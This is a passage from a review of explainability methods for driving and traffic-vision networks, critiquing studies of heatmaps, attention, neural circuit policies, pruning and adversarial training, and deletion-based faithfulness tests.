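| Stop sign | 0.09 → 0.14 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| Leaving the road | 0.05 → 0.02 | 0.02 → 0.04 |
| Running out of time | 0.06 → 0.02 | 0.12 → 0.08 |
| Getting stuck | 0.06 → 0.01 | 0.30 → 0.10 |

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn attribute the rise in stop-sign infractions to speed. Most stop signs on the LAV routes are words painted on the road, which are visible only briefly. The simulator records an infraction unless the car slows to 2 metres per second inside a set area, and TCP often does this by accident because it drives hesitantly. The explanation is plausible, but it means that an infraction rate can change when the model's perception has not. They also say the stop-sign result reverses on the leaderboard, where signs are more often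 upright, but the two rates there are equal.

### Variation between training runs

The five test runs repeat the drive without retraining the model. *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (2020) found that the random seed used in training was the main source of variation in CARLA results. For one model, the best seed had twice the success rate of the worst. For this reason, *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), which also uses the LAV routes, trained each design with three seeds and tested every resulting model nine times. The simulator also adds variation. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) ran the same scenario five times with the same seed and got two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision.

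An experiment with the weight of the diversity loss gives an idea of how large this variation might be. Mirzaie and Rosenhahn tested six weights on the LAV routes:

| Weight | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 42.9 | 55.6 | 48.2 | 44.0 | 60.4 | 52.7 |

The scores rise and fall without a pattern as the loss's weight changes, whereas a steady effect should give similar scores at neighbouring weights. Four of the six scores are below plain TCP's 53.1. The researchers chose the best weight, 0.00005, and also picked the best of three saved versions of the model based on how each drove on the validation routes. Picking the highest of several noisy scores makes a method look better than it is.

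The leaderboard result is stronger evidence because nobody could tune a model on its secret routes, but the baseline is uncertain. TCP's developers reported a driving score of 69, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's reproduction got 58.6, and a reproduction in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) got 48. The gaps between these TCP scores are about as large as the 12-point gain, and DTCP scored less than two points above TCP's originally reported score. The loss probably helped, since the score rose for two models and on two sets of routes, but the size of its effect is unclear.

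### A larger highlighted area

To measure explainability, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn compared heatmaps of TCP and DTCP with the bounding boxes of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. Average ground truth coverage, the share of the boxes that the heatmap highlights, rose in all four towns they examined, from 0.06–0.09 with TCP to 0.27–0.33 with DTCP. Intersection over union and saliency coverage stayed at 0.01 or 0.02, so about 98% of the highlighted area lay outside the boxes with or without the diversity loss.

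The highlighted area probably grew, as the earlier figures for one of these towns suggested. The intersection over union between heatmap and road surface supports this, rising from 0.01 or 0.02 to between 0.30 and 0.41. This score can't exceed the share of the road that the heatmap covers, so DTCP's heatmaps highlighted at least 30% to 41% of the road on average. Overlap with pavements also rose. A pedestrian crossing the road would often fall inside such a large area, whether or not the network had singled out the pedestrian.

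Mirzaie and Rosenhahn regard attention to roads and pavements as human-like. That may be right, since drivers need to watch the road, but it is a different claim from saying that the model focuses more on the objects involved in infractions. Boggust and colleagues warn that a stricter threshold, which highlights fewer pixels, tends to raise saliency coverage and lower ground truth coverage. One of the thresholds they tried always keeps the same number of pixels. If Mirzaie and Rosenhahn had kept the top 10% of pixels for both models, DTCP could have gained coverage only by placing its highlights better.

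A larger highlighted area may even be worse by the standards of Zhang's group, because SOB's simplification loss favours a heatmap with one bright object, while the diversity loss favours peaks all over the image. No drivers rated DTCP's heatmaps, so there is no direct evidence about which kind people would find more persuasive.

### What Eigen-CAM shows

The heatmaps come from Eigen-CAM (Bany Muhammad and Yeasin, 2020), a method that uses neither gradients nor the network's output. It takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, finds the weighted combination that accounts for the most variation (the first principal component), and displays the value of that combination at each position. When Bany Muhammad and Yeasin added noise that made a classifier change its answer, the heatmap stayed almost the same. They count this as robustness, but it is a serious fault for someone who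 wants to know why the answer changed.

*Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) likewise notes that Eigen-CAM does not reflect a feature's contribution to the predicted class. In TCP, randomizing the weights of every layer after the backbone would make the car drive at random but leave the heatmap for a given image unchanged. The coverage scores therefore describe the backbone's features, and a deletion test would be needed to connect those features to the car's actions.

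The diversity loss also makes Eigen-CAM a poorer summary of the feature maps. In the four-position example, a single component captures everything in both maps when they peak at the first position. If they peak at different positions, two components are equally important and the choice of which to display is arbitrary, so the heatmap could mark the first position, the second or both. The effect would be less extreme with hundreds of maps, but one component still represents less of their content as the maps become more varied.

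### Saliency and steering

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn also calculated the correlation between "saliency mass", the amount of saliency in the heatmap, and the steering signal from each branch. The square of this correlation is the share of the variation in steering that saliency mass accounts for.

| Steering signal | TCP correlation | DTCP correlation | TCP share | DTCP share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control branch | −0.223 | +0.122 | 5.0% | 1.5% |
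| Path branch | −0.060 | +0.186 | 0.4% | 3.5% |

For the path branch, saliency explains about ten times as much of the variation in steering in DTCP as in TCP. For the control branch, it explains more than three times as much in TCP as in DTCP. The paper's table correctly gives the control branch's DTCP-to-TCP ratio as 0.30, but the text describes it as a threefold advantage for DTCP. In every case, saliency explains at most 5% of the variation.

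Steering values range from −1 to +1, with opposite signs for left and right. If saliency mass is the total brightness of the heatmap, a positive correlation between the two means only that the heatmap tends to be brighter when the car steers to one side. The paper nevertheless treats DTCP's positive correlations as evidence that DTCP attends to relevant cues.

The differences between the correlations also look more certain than they are. The reported test statistics, 7.8 and 5.6, imply about 1,010 independent observations per model, but successive frames of a drive are nearly identical. Pooling different drives can distort a correlation too. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a driving model's attention to other road users rises with collision risk. The correlation was 0.088 when all the drives were pooled, but averaged 0.291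 within individual drives that had enough variation in risk.

### Whether explainability improved the driving

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn conclude that better interpretability correlates with fewer infractions and plays a crucial role in driving performance. Their heatmap evidence compares only TCP and DTCP, and with two models, any two quantities that differ between them will appear related. Measuring the heatmaps of all six models in the weight experiment would have tested this better.

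The detailed results don't fit well with the idea that higher coverage caused safer driving. Coverage rose most for pedestrians, from 0.07 to 0.60 in one town, but plain TCP already had 0.00 collisions with pedestrians per kilometre. Coverage of vehicles rose in every town, yet collisions with vehicles became slightly more frequent on the leaderboard. Collisions with scenery fell sharply on both sets of routes, although scenery isn't one of the four object types that the coverage scores measure. The result for red lights fits better, since coverage of traffic lights rose and violations fell.

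Other experiments show that attention and driving performance can change separately. Benabdelouahad and colleagues compared driving models with the same architecture and training data but different rewards. The planned route received 33.5% of the attention in one model and 16.4% in another, but their accuracy was almost the same, at 97.3% and 97.4%. In *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, a loss that steered attention towards labelled objects and road markings raised the driving score from 60.5 to 85.7. Multiplying the camera image by a mask of these regions, without the attention loss, raised it to 77.3. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the information in the masks, regardless of how the network's attention maps look.

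Heatmaps that fall on objects can still mark the wrong ones. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, studied PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of objects instead of an image. In more than 80,000 CARLA scenes, they removed each object in turn and counted it as relevant if the planned speed or path changed by more than the planner's normal noise. They then checked whether the planner's attention weights identified the same objects. On straight single-lane roads with one relevant object, the weights identified it 98% of the time, usually because it was the vehicle directly ahead. When two objects were relevant, the weights identified fewer than half of them. On the same simple roads, with a stricter threshold meant to reduce false alarms, only 28% of the single objects identified by the weights affected the plan.

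The best explanation for Mirzaie and Rosenhahn's results is therefore that adding one loss term changed the backbone's features, which changed both the heatmaps and the driving. The results are evidence that a model's heatmaps can change in this way without making it drive worse. Showing that the heatmap change mattered for safety would require looking within a single model, for example by checking whether coverage of a vehicle drops shortly before the car hits it. ThirdEye, described in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), relies on a link of this kind because it turns attention maps into scores meant to predict failures. Even a reliable warning signal would not establish the cause of a failure, since fog could spoil both the heatmap and the driving. Establishing the cause would require intervening on the features themselves.

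## Steering networks with different architectures

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn changed a loss function but kept the architecture the same. In steering research, many groups have instead built different networks for nearly the same task, turning images from a front camera into a steering command. Most of these studies date from before 2025, and they differ in their data and explanation methods as well as their networks.

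### Compared with which angle?

A steering command is a number, which is harder to explain than a class. Someone who asks why a model output "brake" is implicitly comparing braking with not braking, but a steering angle has no such natural alternative. Even 0° is a command to drive straight ahead rather than a neutral baseline. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) therefore argues that the user should include a reference value in the question, for example by asking why an item costs 1,200 dollars instead of its usual 1,000.

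Suppose a car enters a right-hand bend with a van parked on the right, and the network computes the angle as 6b − 4v degrees, where positive means right. Here b is the sharpness of the bend, from 0 to 1, and v is 1 if the van is there. With b = 1 and v = 1, the network steers 2° to the right. The explanation depends on the scene chosen for comparison:

| Reference scene | Reference angle | Due to the bend | Due to the van | Total difference |
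|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, no van | 0° | +6° | −4° | +2° |
| Same bend, no van | 6° | 0° | −4° | −4° |
| Straight road, van | −4° | +6° | 0° | +6° |
| Gentle bend (b = ⅓), no van | 2° | +4° | −4° | 0° |

Every row is correct, but a passenger who wonders why the car is taking the bend so wide needs the second. A heatmap based on the third row would not highlight the van. The last row shows that even a reference angle may not be enough. The gentle bend gives the same 2° as the actual scene, yet the bend and the van each account for 4° of steering, in opposite directions.

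Explanation methods often have a built-in reference that is easy to miss. Occlusion compares the steering angle with the network's output when a grey patch covers part of the image. *Semantic Label Reduction Techniques for Autonomous Driving* (2019) applied Grad-CAM to a steering network. Standard Grad-CAM discards negative values, so in this example it would highlight the bend and hide the van. If the engineer had defined left as positive, it would do the opposite, although the car would drive the same way.

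Deletion curves are also harder to interpret. *BEExAI* (2024) points out that masking important features can move a numerical prediction up or down. Covering the van changes the angle by 4°, from 2° to 6°. Covering the bend as well brings it to 0°, only 2° from the original, so covering more of the image appears to have less effect.

Heatmaps can be tested by moving parts of the image instead of removing them. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network...* (2017) did this for PilotNet, an early convolutional steering network, by sliding only the highlighted pixels sideways. The steering angle changed in proportion to the shift, by nearly as much as when the whole image moved. Sliding only the background had a much smaller effect. This test uses the original image as its reference, and the expected direction of the change is known in advance, since a car should follow a road that moves to the right.

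### Attention with causal filtering

Kim and Canny added attention to a steering network in 2017. Its convolutional layers divide the image into a grid of 10 × 20 positions with 64 features each. At every time step, the attention module gives each position a weight, and the 200 weights add up to 1. The network multiplies the features by these weights and passes them to an LSTM and an output layer, which predict the curvature of the car's path. (Curvature is 1 divided by the turning radius. Unlike the angle of the steering wheel, it doesn't depend on the car's steering geometry.)

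Removing the attention module gives a direct comparison. These are the average errors on test drives, in degrees of steering:

| Dataset | Fully connected layers, no attention | LSTM, no attention | LSTM with attention (three settings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 2.54 | 2.58 | 2.44–2.56 |
| Hyundai | 1.27 | 1.57 | 1.18–1.25 |
| Udacity | 4.12 | 4.15 | 4.15–4.19 |

Attention made little difference on two datasets and helped on the Hyundai one, which has only about an hour of driving. The three settings differ in the strength of a loss penalty that pushes attention to cover more of the image over time. This penalty visibly widened the heatmaps but hardly affected the error, so on this task a developer can change how the heatmaps look without losing much accuracy.

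Part of the reason may be that this kind of attention restricts the network very little. Earlier attention models averaged the features over all positions. Kim and Canny keep the features of each position separate, which they found much more accurate. A position with a small weight can still affect the steering if later layers amplify it. They cite a stricter, earlier driving network by Chen and colleagues that first predicts quantities people can name, such as the distance to the car ahead, and then steers from those alone. According to Kim and Canny, this intermediate step made control at least 40% less accurate.

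Their causal filter, which blacks out the attended blobs one at a time, discarded 62% of them as irrelevant on the Comma.ai data and 58% on the Hyundai data. A viewer who assumed that every region highlighted in the unfiltered heatmap affected the steering would therefore have been wrong about most of them. This result from driving directly supports the doubts about attention raised in language research.

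Kim and Canny describe the filter's criterion both as an effect on the network's output and as a loss of accuracy, and these can give different results. Suppose the human driver steered 2° and the network outputs 3°. If blacking out a blob changes the output to 1°, the output has moved by 2°, but the error is still 1°. A filter based on accuracy would discard the blob. It would also discard a shadow that pulls the car off course, because removing the shadow makes the steering more accurate. An engineer investigating a mistake would want to see that shadow, so the filter should compare the new output with the network's original output, not with the human's steering.

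### Six networks and GradSUM

*The Application of Attribution Methods to Explain an End-To-End Model* (Chalom, 2024), a master's dissertation at the University of the Witwatersrand, summarised what networks respond to over a whole round of training instead of looking at single heatmaps. It reproduced the PilotNet set-up, with one front camera and a steering angle as the only output, and trained six convolutional architectures on it. Two were deliberately simple and served as controls.

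The summary method, GradSUM, combines each Grad-CAM heatmap with a segmentation map that labels classes such as roads, vehicles and buildings. It adds up the importance in each class to produce a profile of the network for each epoch. A developer can then see whether importance shifts during training, for example from the sky to the road, which a handful of selected heatmaps can't reliably show.

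Chalom interpreted the profiles as showing that three of the six networks had learned meaningful information about the scene and the other three had not. The two simple networks had total activations close to zero. They had done well on the training data, measured by steering error and by how often a human would have to take over, but did badly on other data. GradSUM's results therefore matched the driving results on which networks had failed to learn the task. A developer looking only at training performance would have missed these failures.

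The near-zero totals may have another cause. Standard Grad-CAM sets the entire heatmap to zero if its weighted sum is negative everywhere. If right is positive, a network that was steering left could therefore get a blank heatmap however much it had learned. Running GradSUM again with the sign of the angle reversed would show whether this had happened. The class totals, like the objectification degree, also need to be compared with the share of the image that each class covers.

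### Neural circuit policies

Neural circuit policies (NCPs) are small, sparsely connected networks modelled loosely on the nervous system of a roundworm. *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) presents one that steers a car, and *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (Hasani, 2020) describes the experiments in detail. Convolutional layers reduce each image to 32 numbers, which feed a control network of 19 artificial neurons in three layers: interneurons, command neurons that also connect to one another, and a single motor neuron that outputs the curvature of the path. Each neuron follows a differential equation in which its inputs affect how quickly it reacts.

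The researchers compared the NCP with an LSTM and a CT-RNN, a simpler continuous-time network. All three received their input from convolutional layers of the same design. A fourth network, adapted from PilotNet, had a wider last convolutional layer and large fully connected layers, but no recurrent part.

| Network | Units after the convolutional layers | Parameters in the control part | Squared error on recorded drives | Variation explained by one component |
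|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCP | 19 | 1,065 | 3.22 ± 3.92 | 92% |
| CT-RNN | 64 | 6,273 | 3.43 ± 4.55 | 60% |
| LSTM | 64 | 24,897 | 3.17 ± 3.85 | 51% |
| Convolutional only | 1,100 | 5.07 million (whole network) | 4.28 ± 4.63 | 83% |

*The errors are means and standard deviations over ten test sets. The last column is the share of the variation in the units' activity, while driving, that a single principal component captures.*

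The NCP's control part has about 1/23 as many parameters as the LSTM's. But the shared convolutional layers have another 79,420, so the complete NCP is only 23% smaller than the complete LSTM. The control part accounts for 1.3% of the NCP's parameters.

On recorded drives, the errors of the three recurrent networks are too close to rank. The researchers also had the networks steer a real car around a private track at about 16 km/h. Each network drove five laps with normal images and two laps at each of three levels of random pixel noise. The noise was severe, with a standard deviation of 0.32 to 0.55 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The researchers counted a crash when the car left the road and a person had to steer it back. The NCP performed best as the noise increased. The LSTM left the road when the images were noisy, although it had the lowest error on recorded drives.

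The researchers made heatmaps with VisualBackProp, which averages the feature maps of the last convolutional layer into a single grid. It then enlarges the grid, multiplies it by the averaged feature maps of the previous layer, and repeats these steps back to the first layer. The NCP's heatmaps were brightest near the horizon of the road. The LSTM's and the purely convolutional network's heatmaps mostly marked the roadsides, and the CT-RNN's changed with the lighting. The researchers also compared heatmaps of the same frame with and without noise, using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images. Noise changed the NCP's heatmaps the least.

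This is weaker evidence about the 19 neurons than it appears, because VisualBackProp, like Eigen-CAM, ignores everything after the convolutional layers. The control part can have affected the heatmaps only by shaping what those layers learned in training. The networks were also trained differently. The NCP's convolutional layers had one twentieth the learning rate of the other networks', and the NCP trained for 55 epochs, compared with 12 for the LSTM. Slower learning might itself produce more stable features. Training the LSTM's convolutional layers at the NCP's rate would show how much of the difference comes from the architecture.

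Stability also differs from faithfulness. If noise makes a network steer off the road, a faithful heatmap may have to change, because the network may be responding to something different.

### Sparse wiring and the type of neuron

The NCP differs from the LSTM in size, wiring and type of neuron. Farsang, Lechner and colleagues (2024) separated some of these factors in *Learning with Chemical versus Electrical Synapses Does it Make a Difference?* They combined each of two types of neuron, the NCP's original "liquid time-constant" (LTC) neuron and the simpler CT-RNN neuron, with both sparse NCP wiring and full wiring, in which every neuron connects to every other. They trained each version five times.

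| Neuron | Wiring | Neurons | Parameters | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTC | Sparse | 19 | 1,833 | 0.173 ± 0.021 |
| LTC | Full | 19 | 6,365 | 0.200 ± 0.027 |
| CT-RNN | Sparse | 19 | 482 | 0.174 ± 0.012 |
| CT-RNN | Sparse | 64 | 1,828 | 0.163 ± 0.017 |
| CT-RNN | Full | 64 | 8,320 | 0.219 ± 0.015 |

Each design then made 125 simulated drives per season. Only the fully wired CT-RNN left the road with normal images or with the lowest noise level from the track test, and in winter it left the road even without noise. Sparse wiring therefore made networks with the simpler neurons safer, while networks with LTC neurons stayed on the road with either kind of wiring. The baseline in the original comparison may have performed poorly more because of its full wiring than because of its type of neuron.

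Farsang and colleagues also propose measuring the interpretability of the neurons themselves by the average strength of the correlation between each neuron's activity and the curvature of the road. Its advantage over the heatmaps is that it covers the control part of the network. But 19 neurons that all copied the steering command would score very well, and an engineer would learn almost nothing from that score about how the network had arrived at the command.

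### Convolutional networks and transformers

Transformers have replaced convolutional networks in much of computer vision, but the most systematic comparison of heatmaps from the two comes from image classification rather than steering. The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues ranked explanation methods by how often the brightest pixel fell on the object, and compared the rankings between networks. The average rank correlation was 0.35, and the correlation between the convolutional network and one of the newest transformers was 0.17. A steering study that compared the two kinds of network using Grad-CAM could therefore find the opposite difference with another method.

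The benchmark also shows how much the stability of heatmaps depends on the method used to produce them. The researchers altered images slightly and measured how much each heatmap changed. Grad-CAM's heatmaps were much less stable on a standard vision transformer (1.94) than on the convolutional network (0.27), but attention rollout's heatmaps on the same transformer were the most stable of all (0.09). Their brightest pixel fell inside the object's bounding box 64% of the time, compared with about 61% for a random pixel. The most stable heatmaps were thus nearly useless for finding the object, which is another reason not to treat the NCP's heatmaps as better explanations just because they are stable.

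The networks in the benchmark have between 9 million and 88 million parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of architecture from that of size.

### Whether fewer units make a network more explainable

A network with 19 control neurons is small enough for a person to look at all of them. Hasani plotted each neuron's activity along the test track. One interneuron became active in left turns and another in right turns, while one command neuron was active on straight stretches and switched off in left turns. In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani said that people can identify the role of every cell in any driving decision, and that this is impossible for larger deep learning models.

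The plots show when a neuron is active, but not whether the car needs it. Testing that would mean silencing the left-turn neuron and seeing whether the car still turns left. With 19 neurons, silencing each one alone takes 19 tests, and silencing every pair takes another 171. For the convolutional network's 1,100 units, the pairs alone would take about 600,000. A small control part makes it practical to test neurons thoroughly this way, which may be its most useful property for explanation. The approach can still be used to some extent in larger networks. Another chapter of Hasani's thesis studies individual LSTM cells, partly by removing them and measuring the loss of accuracy.

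The number of units also does not reliably indicate how simple a network's activity is. A single component captures 92% of the variation in the small NCP, but it also captures 83% in the convolutional network, which has 1,100 units, and only 51% in the LSTM, which has 64. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) provides a test of explainability that does not rely on counting units. It uses decision trees to describe the behaviours that emerge in a trained network, then judges against those descriptions how cleanly the neurons separate the behaviours.

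Smaller networks don't consistently produce tidier heatmaps. Nishankar and colleagues tested two sizes of the same transformer, EfficientViT. Grad-CAM put 39% of its importance on the object in the smaller network and 27% in the larger. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradients vary when you add noise to the image, put 54% on the object in the smaller network and 57% in the larger. In Chalom's study, the simple networks had the least informative profiles.

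The main obstacle to explaining a driving mistake is usually the convolutional layers, which are as large with an NCP as with an LSTM. Suppose the car swerves left because of a shadow. An engineer can see from the plots that the left-turn interneuron became active, and from its connections which of the 32 incoming numbers contributed. But those numbers have no agreed meanings, so the engineer still needs a heatmap, tested by intervention, to find out that the signal came from a shadow.

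## Recognising traffic signs and pedestrians

Explanations are easier to check for a network that only recognises objects than for one that drives. A traffic sign has one correct label, so if a network labels a 50 km/h sign as 80, an engineer knows that the answer is wrong, that the relevant evidence is inside the sign, and that the error is in the first digit. But if a driving network slows the car to 40 km/h near the same sign, that speed may or may not be reasonable, and the reason could be the sign, a bend or the car in front.

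The outline of a sign isn't enough to define a correct heatmap, because a network may also use the background. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) removes this ambiguity by placing six kinds of geometric shape on backgrounds that have the same distribution for every shape. The background can't help a network tell the shapes apart, so a heatmap that marks it is wrong.

On real roads the background can help a network recognise a sign. Signs that warn of deer, for example, tend to stand among trees. In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) rendered 82 types of German sign in either typical or random surroundings. Networks trained on typical surroundings generally placed slightly less importance on the sign than networks trained on random ones. They were also more accurate on new pictures with typical surroundings,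 though only by a few hundredths of a percentage point, and usually slightly less accurate on pictures with random surroundings. Using the background can therefore be sensible as long as it still predicts the sign.

### Pruning and adversarial training

In *Smaller is Better*, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether the training procedure changes a sign classifier's heatmaps. They used LISA, a dataset of 47 types of American sign, and GTSRB, which has more than 50,000 images of 43 types of German sign. Their main network was VGG-16, a convolutional classifier. They made the heatmaps with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the plain gradient over copies of the image with random noise added.

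Natural training, the usual kind, minimises the error on the original images. Adversarial training instead uses images altered to mislead the network:

1. Calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss.
2. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the total change exceeds a limit, ε, reduce it to the limit.
4. Repeat these steps (40 times in this study), then train the network to give the altered image its correct label.

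Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero and keeps them there, normally to make the network smaller and faster. Suwal and colleagues compared three versions. Unstructured pruning removes the smallest weights within each layer, which came to 19% of the total in their study. Global pruning removes the smallest 20% across the whole network. For example, if one layer has weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and another has 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, removing the smallest fifth of each layer deletes 0.5 and 0.05, while removing the smallest fifth of the whole network deletes 0.1 and 0.05. Structured pruning removes entire filters or channels, in this case 10% of each layer except the last.

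The researchers pruned some networks before training, when the weights were still random, and others after training, with or without fine-tuning for 50 more epochs. They expected pruned networks to rely on fewer features and so to have sparser, more faithful heatmaps.

They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 if every pixel has the same importance and approaches 1 if a single pixel has all of it. With the d pixels sorted from least to most important, and s(k) as the share of total importance that belongs to the k-th pixel:

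G = 1 − 2 × sum over k of s(k) × (d − k + 0.5) ÷ d

Four pixels with shares of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 have a Gini index of 0.40. Rearranging the pixels doesn't change the index, so a heatmap concentrated on the sign can score the same as one with equally bright pixels scattered across the background.

### The ROAD test

ROAD ("remove and debias") is a relative of the deletion curve. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. It tracks a classifier's accuracy over many images instead of the probability for one image:

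1. Rank each image's pixels by importance, according to the heatmap.
2. Remove a set share of them, starting with the most important.
3. Replace each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12. If some neighbours are missing too, solve the equations for all the missing pixels together.
4. Add a little random noise, so that the filled areas are harder to recognise.
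5. Measure the classifier's accuracy on the altered images, then repeat with a larger share removed.

If accuracy falls quickly, the heatmap has found pixels that the classifier needs.

How removed pixels are filled matters because the shape or position of a constant-colour patch can reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to determine whether an object is on the left or the right, and the heatmap correctly marks the object. Greying out those pixels hides the object, but a network that has learned to use the patch's position can still answer correctly. Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the shapes of the removed regions, and it classified almost 80% of small photographs correctly, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

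When removed pixels were filled with a constant colour, the ranking of eight explanation methods depended heavily on whether the most or the least important pixels were removed first. The rankings from the two orders had a correlation of 0.01. Filling the pixels from their neighbours raised the correlation to 0.58.

### Accuracy, sparsity and faithfulness on traffic signs

The table gives the results for VGG-16. Ranges cover the three kinds of pruning and, for the Gini index, the three explanation methods.

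| Training | Accuracy on LISA, % | Accuracy on GTSRB, % | Change in Gini, LISA | Change in Gini, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 97.6 | 99.2 or 99.9 | – | – |
| Adversarial (ε = 0.01) | 97.5 | 98.6 or 99.2 | −0.05 to −0.03 | +0.01 to +0.03 |
| Pruning before training | 91.3 to 94.5 | 94.4 to 99.5 | −0.25 to −0.04 | −0.04 to 0.00 |
| Pruning after training, with fine-tuning | 94.9 to 95.4 | 98.1 to 99.9 | −0.01 to +0.01 | −0.01 to 0.00 |
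| Pruning after training, without fine-tuning | 93.8 to 94.8 | 96.9 to 99.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On LISA, pruning lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points. Even the best pruned network made nearly twice as many errors as the naturally trained one (4.6% against 2.4%). On GTSRB, two kinds of pruning after training reached 99.9% accuracy. The paper lists two accuracies for natural training on GTSRB, so this may be a gain of 0.7 points or no gain.

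Suwal and colleagues' measurements for VGG-16 don't support their claim that pruning makes heatmaps sparser. Pruning after training left the Gini index, which measures sparsity, almost unchanged, and pruning before training usually lowered it. A network with 80% of its weights still connects every pixel to the output along a vast number of paths, which makes this result less surprising.

The researchers argue that the pruned networks' heatmaps still look clearer and follow the outlines of signs better. That is possible, since the Gini index doesn't measure where the importance lies. Both datasets include a bounding box for each sign, so the researchers could have tested this by measuring the share of importance inside each box.

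Faithfulness is the stronger part of the paper's case, but pruning improved it on only one of the two datasets. On LISA, nearly all the pruned networks lost accuracy faster in the ROAD test than the naturally trained one, a sign of more faithful heatmaps. The paper shows this only as curves and gives no single figure for the size of the effect. On GTSRB, the curves for pruned and naturally trained networks overlap, and the adversarially trained network's heatmaps were the least faithful.

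Another possible explanation for the curves, even on LISA, is that pruned networks lose more accuracy when images are damaged. Rong and colleagues designed ROAD to compare explanation methods on one classifier, but here the classifier changes too. Suppose that removing the 20% of pixels ranked highest by the heatmap lowers a natural network's accuracy from 97% to 85%, and a pruned network's from 95% to 65%. If removing a random 20% lowers accuracy to 95% and 70% respectively, the heatmap's ranking accounts for 10 points of the natural network's loss but only 5 of the pruned network's. The pruned network would then have the steeper curve even though its heatmap is less informative.

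This explanation fits the network with structured pruning before training, which had the lowest accuracy on LISA and by far the most spread-out heatmaps, yet one of the steepest SmoothGrad curves. A random-order curve for each network would show how much of the drop comes from fragility.

The effect of pruning also depends on the explanation method. Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, removed up to 70% of the weights of a ResNet-18 that classifies ten kinds of everyday object. Its accuracy stayed between 83% and 86%. The plain gradient was most faithful with about 20% of the weights removed, while integrated gradients improved only beyond 30% and did best at 50% to 70%. But once 30% or more of the weights were removed, the patterns the network had learned for "parachute" increasingly mixed parachutes with unrelated textures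 and scenes.

### Why adversarial training usually gives sparser heatmaps

The fall in sparsity after adversarial training on LISA is unusual. For a linear classifier with weights w, changing every pixel by at most ε can change the score by at most ε × (sum of |w|). Training against such changes therefore penalises the sum of the absolute gradients, which tends to push many small values to zero. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a variant of adversarial training in networks with one hidden layer. In its ResNet-18 experiments, averaged over five training runs, gradients became sparser even when ε was small enough to leave accuracy about the same.

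Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found the largest gains on the datasets with the smallest images, which casts doubt on Suwal and colleagues' suggestion that LISA is different because its images are small. The plain gradient's Gini index rose from 0.54 to 0.74 on pictures of clothing and from 0.49 to 0.68 on small photographs, but only from 0.51 to 0.53 on larger ones. Adversarial training was also weaker on the larger photographs, which may explain the small gain there. Weaker training doesn't explain the LISA result, where raising ε tenfold lowered accuracy from 97% to 93% without improving the index.

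Bhusal and colleagues also found that the sparser heatmaps from adversarially trained networks increased people's trust without being much more faithful. They scored only images that every version of the network classified correctly, so differences in accuracy couldn't affect the comparison directly. On the two datasets with small images, adversarial training changed the plain gradient's ROAD score (higher is better) from 0.22 to 0.21 and from 0.20 to 0.23. When 65 graduate students rated heatmaps from these datasets, their average trust in the classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08 out of 5 with adversarial training, even though the adversarially trained networks were about 10 percentage points less accurate.

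### One pedestrian detector on two datasets

Domain shift is a change in the conditions under which a model works, such as a new city or camera. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) examined how it affects explanations when the model stays the same. The audit applied YOLOv8s, a detector trained on a general collection of photographs, to 300 pedestrians from each of two datasets filmed from moving cars, PIE and JAAD.

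The main explanation method was D-RISE, which runs the detector on 2,000 versions of a picture with random parts blacked out. It then averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the pedestrian easier to detect. The audit applied it to a crop about three times the width and height of the pedestrian's box, so the pedestrian filled roughly a ninth of the area.

The faithfulness score D-Deletion comes from *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) and adapts the deletion curve to detectors. Class probability alone can mislead in a crowd, because "person" may stay probable after the target disappears behind someone else. The audit therefore defined the response as the detector's confidence multiplied by the overlap between the new box and the original one, so a confidence of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.8 give 0.72. It blacked out the most important pixels first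 and measured the area under the response curve, where a smaller area means a more faithful heatmap.

Like other deletion scores, this area depends on the starting response, f₀. Let r(q) be the fraction of f₀ that remains after removing a share q of the pixels. The area is f₀ multiplied by the average of r(q). If two detections lose their response at the same relative rate, but one starts at 0.8 and the other at 0.4, the stronger detection gets twice the area, and its explanation looks half as faithful.

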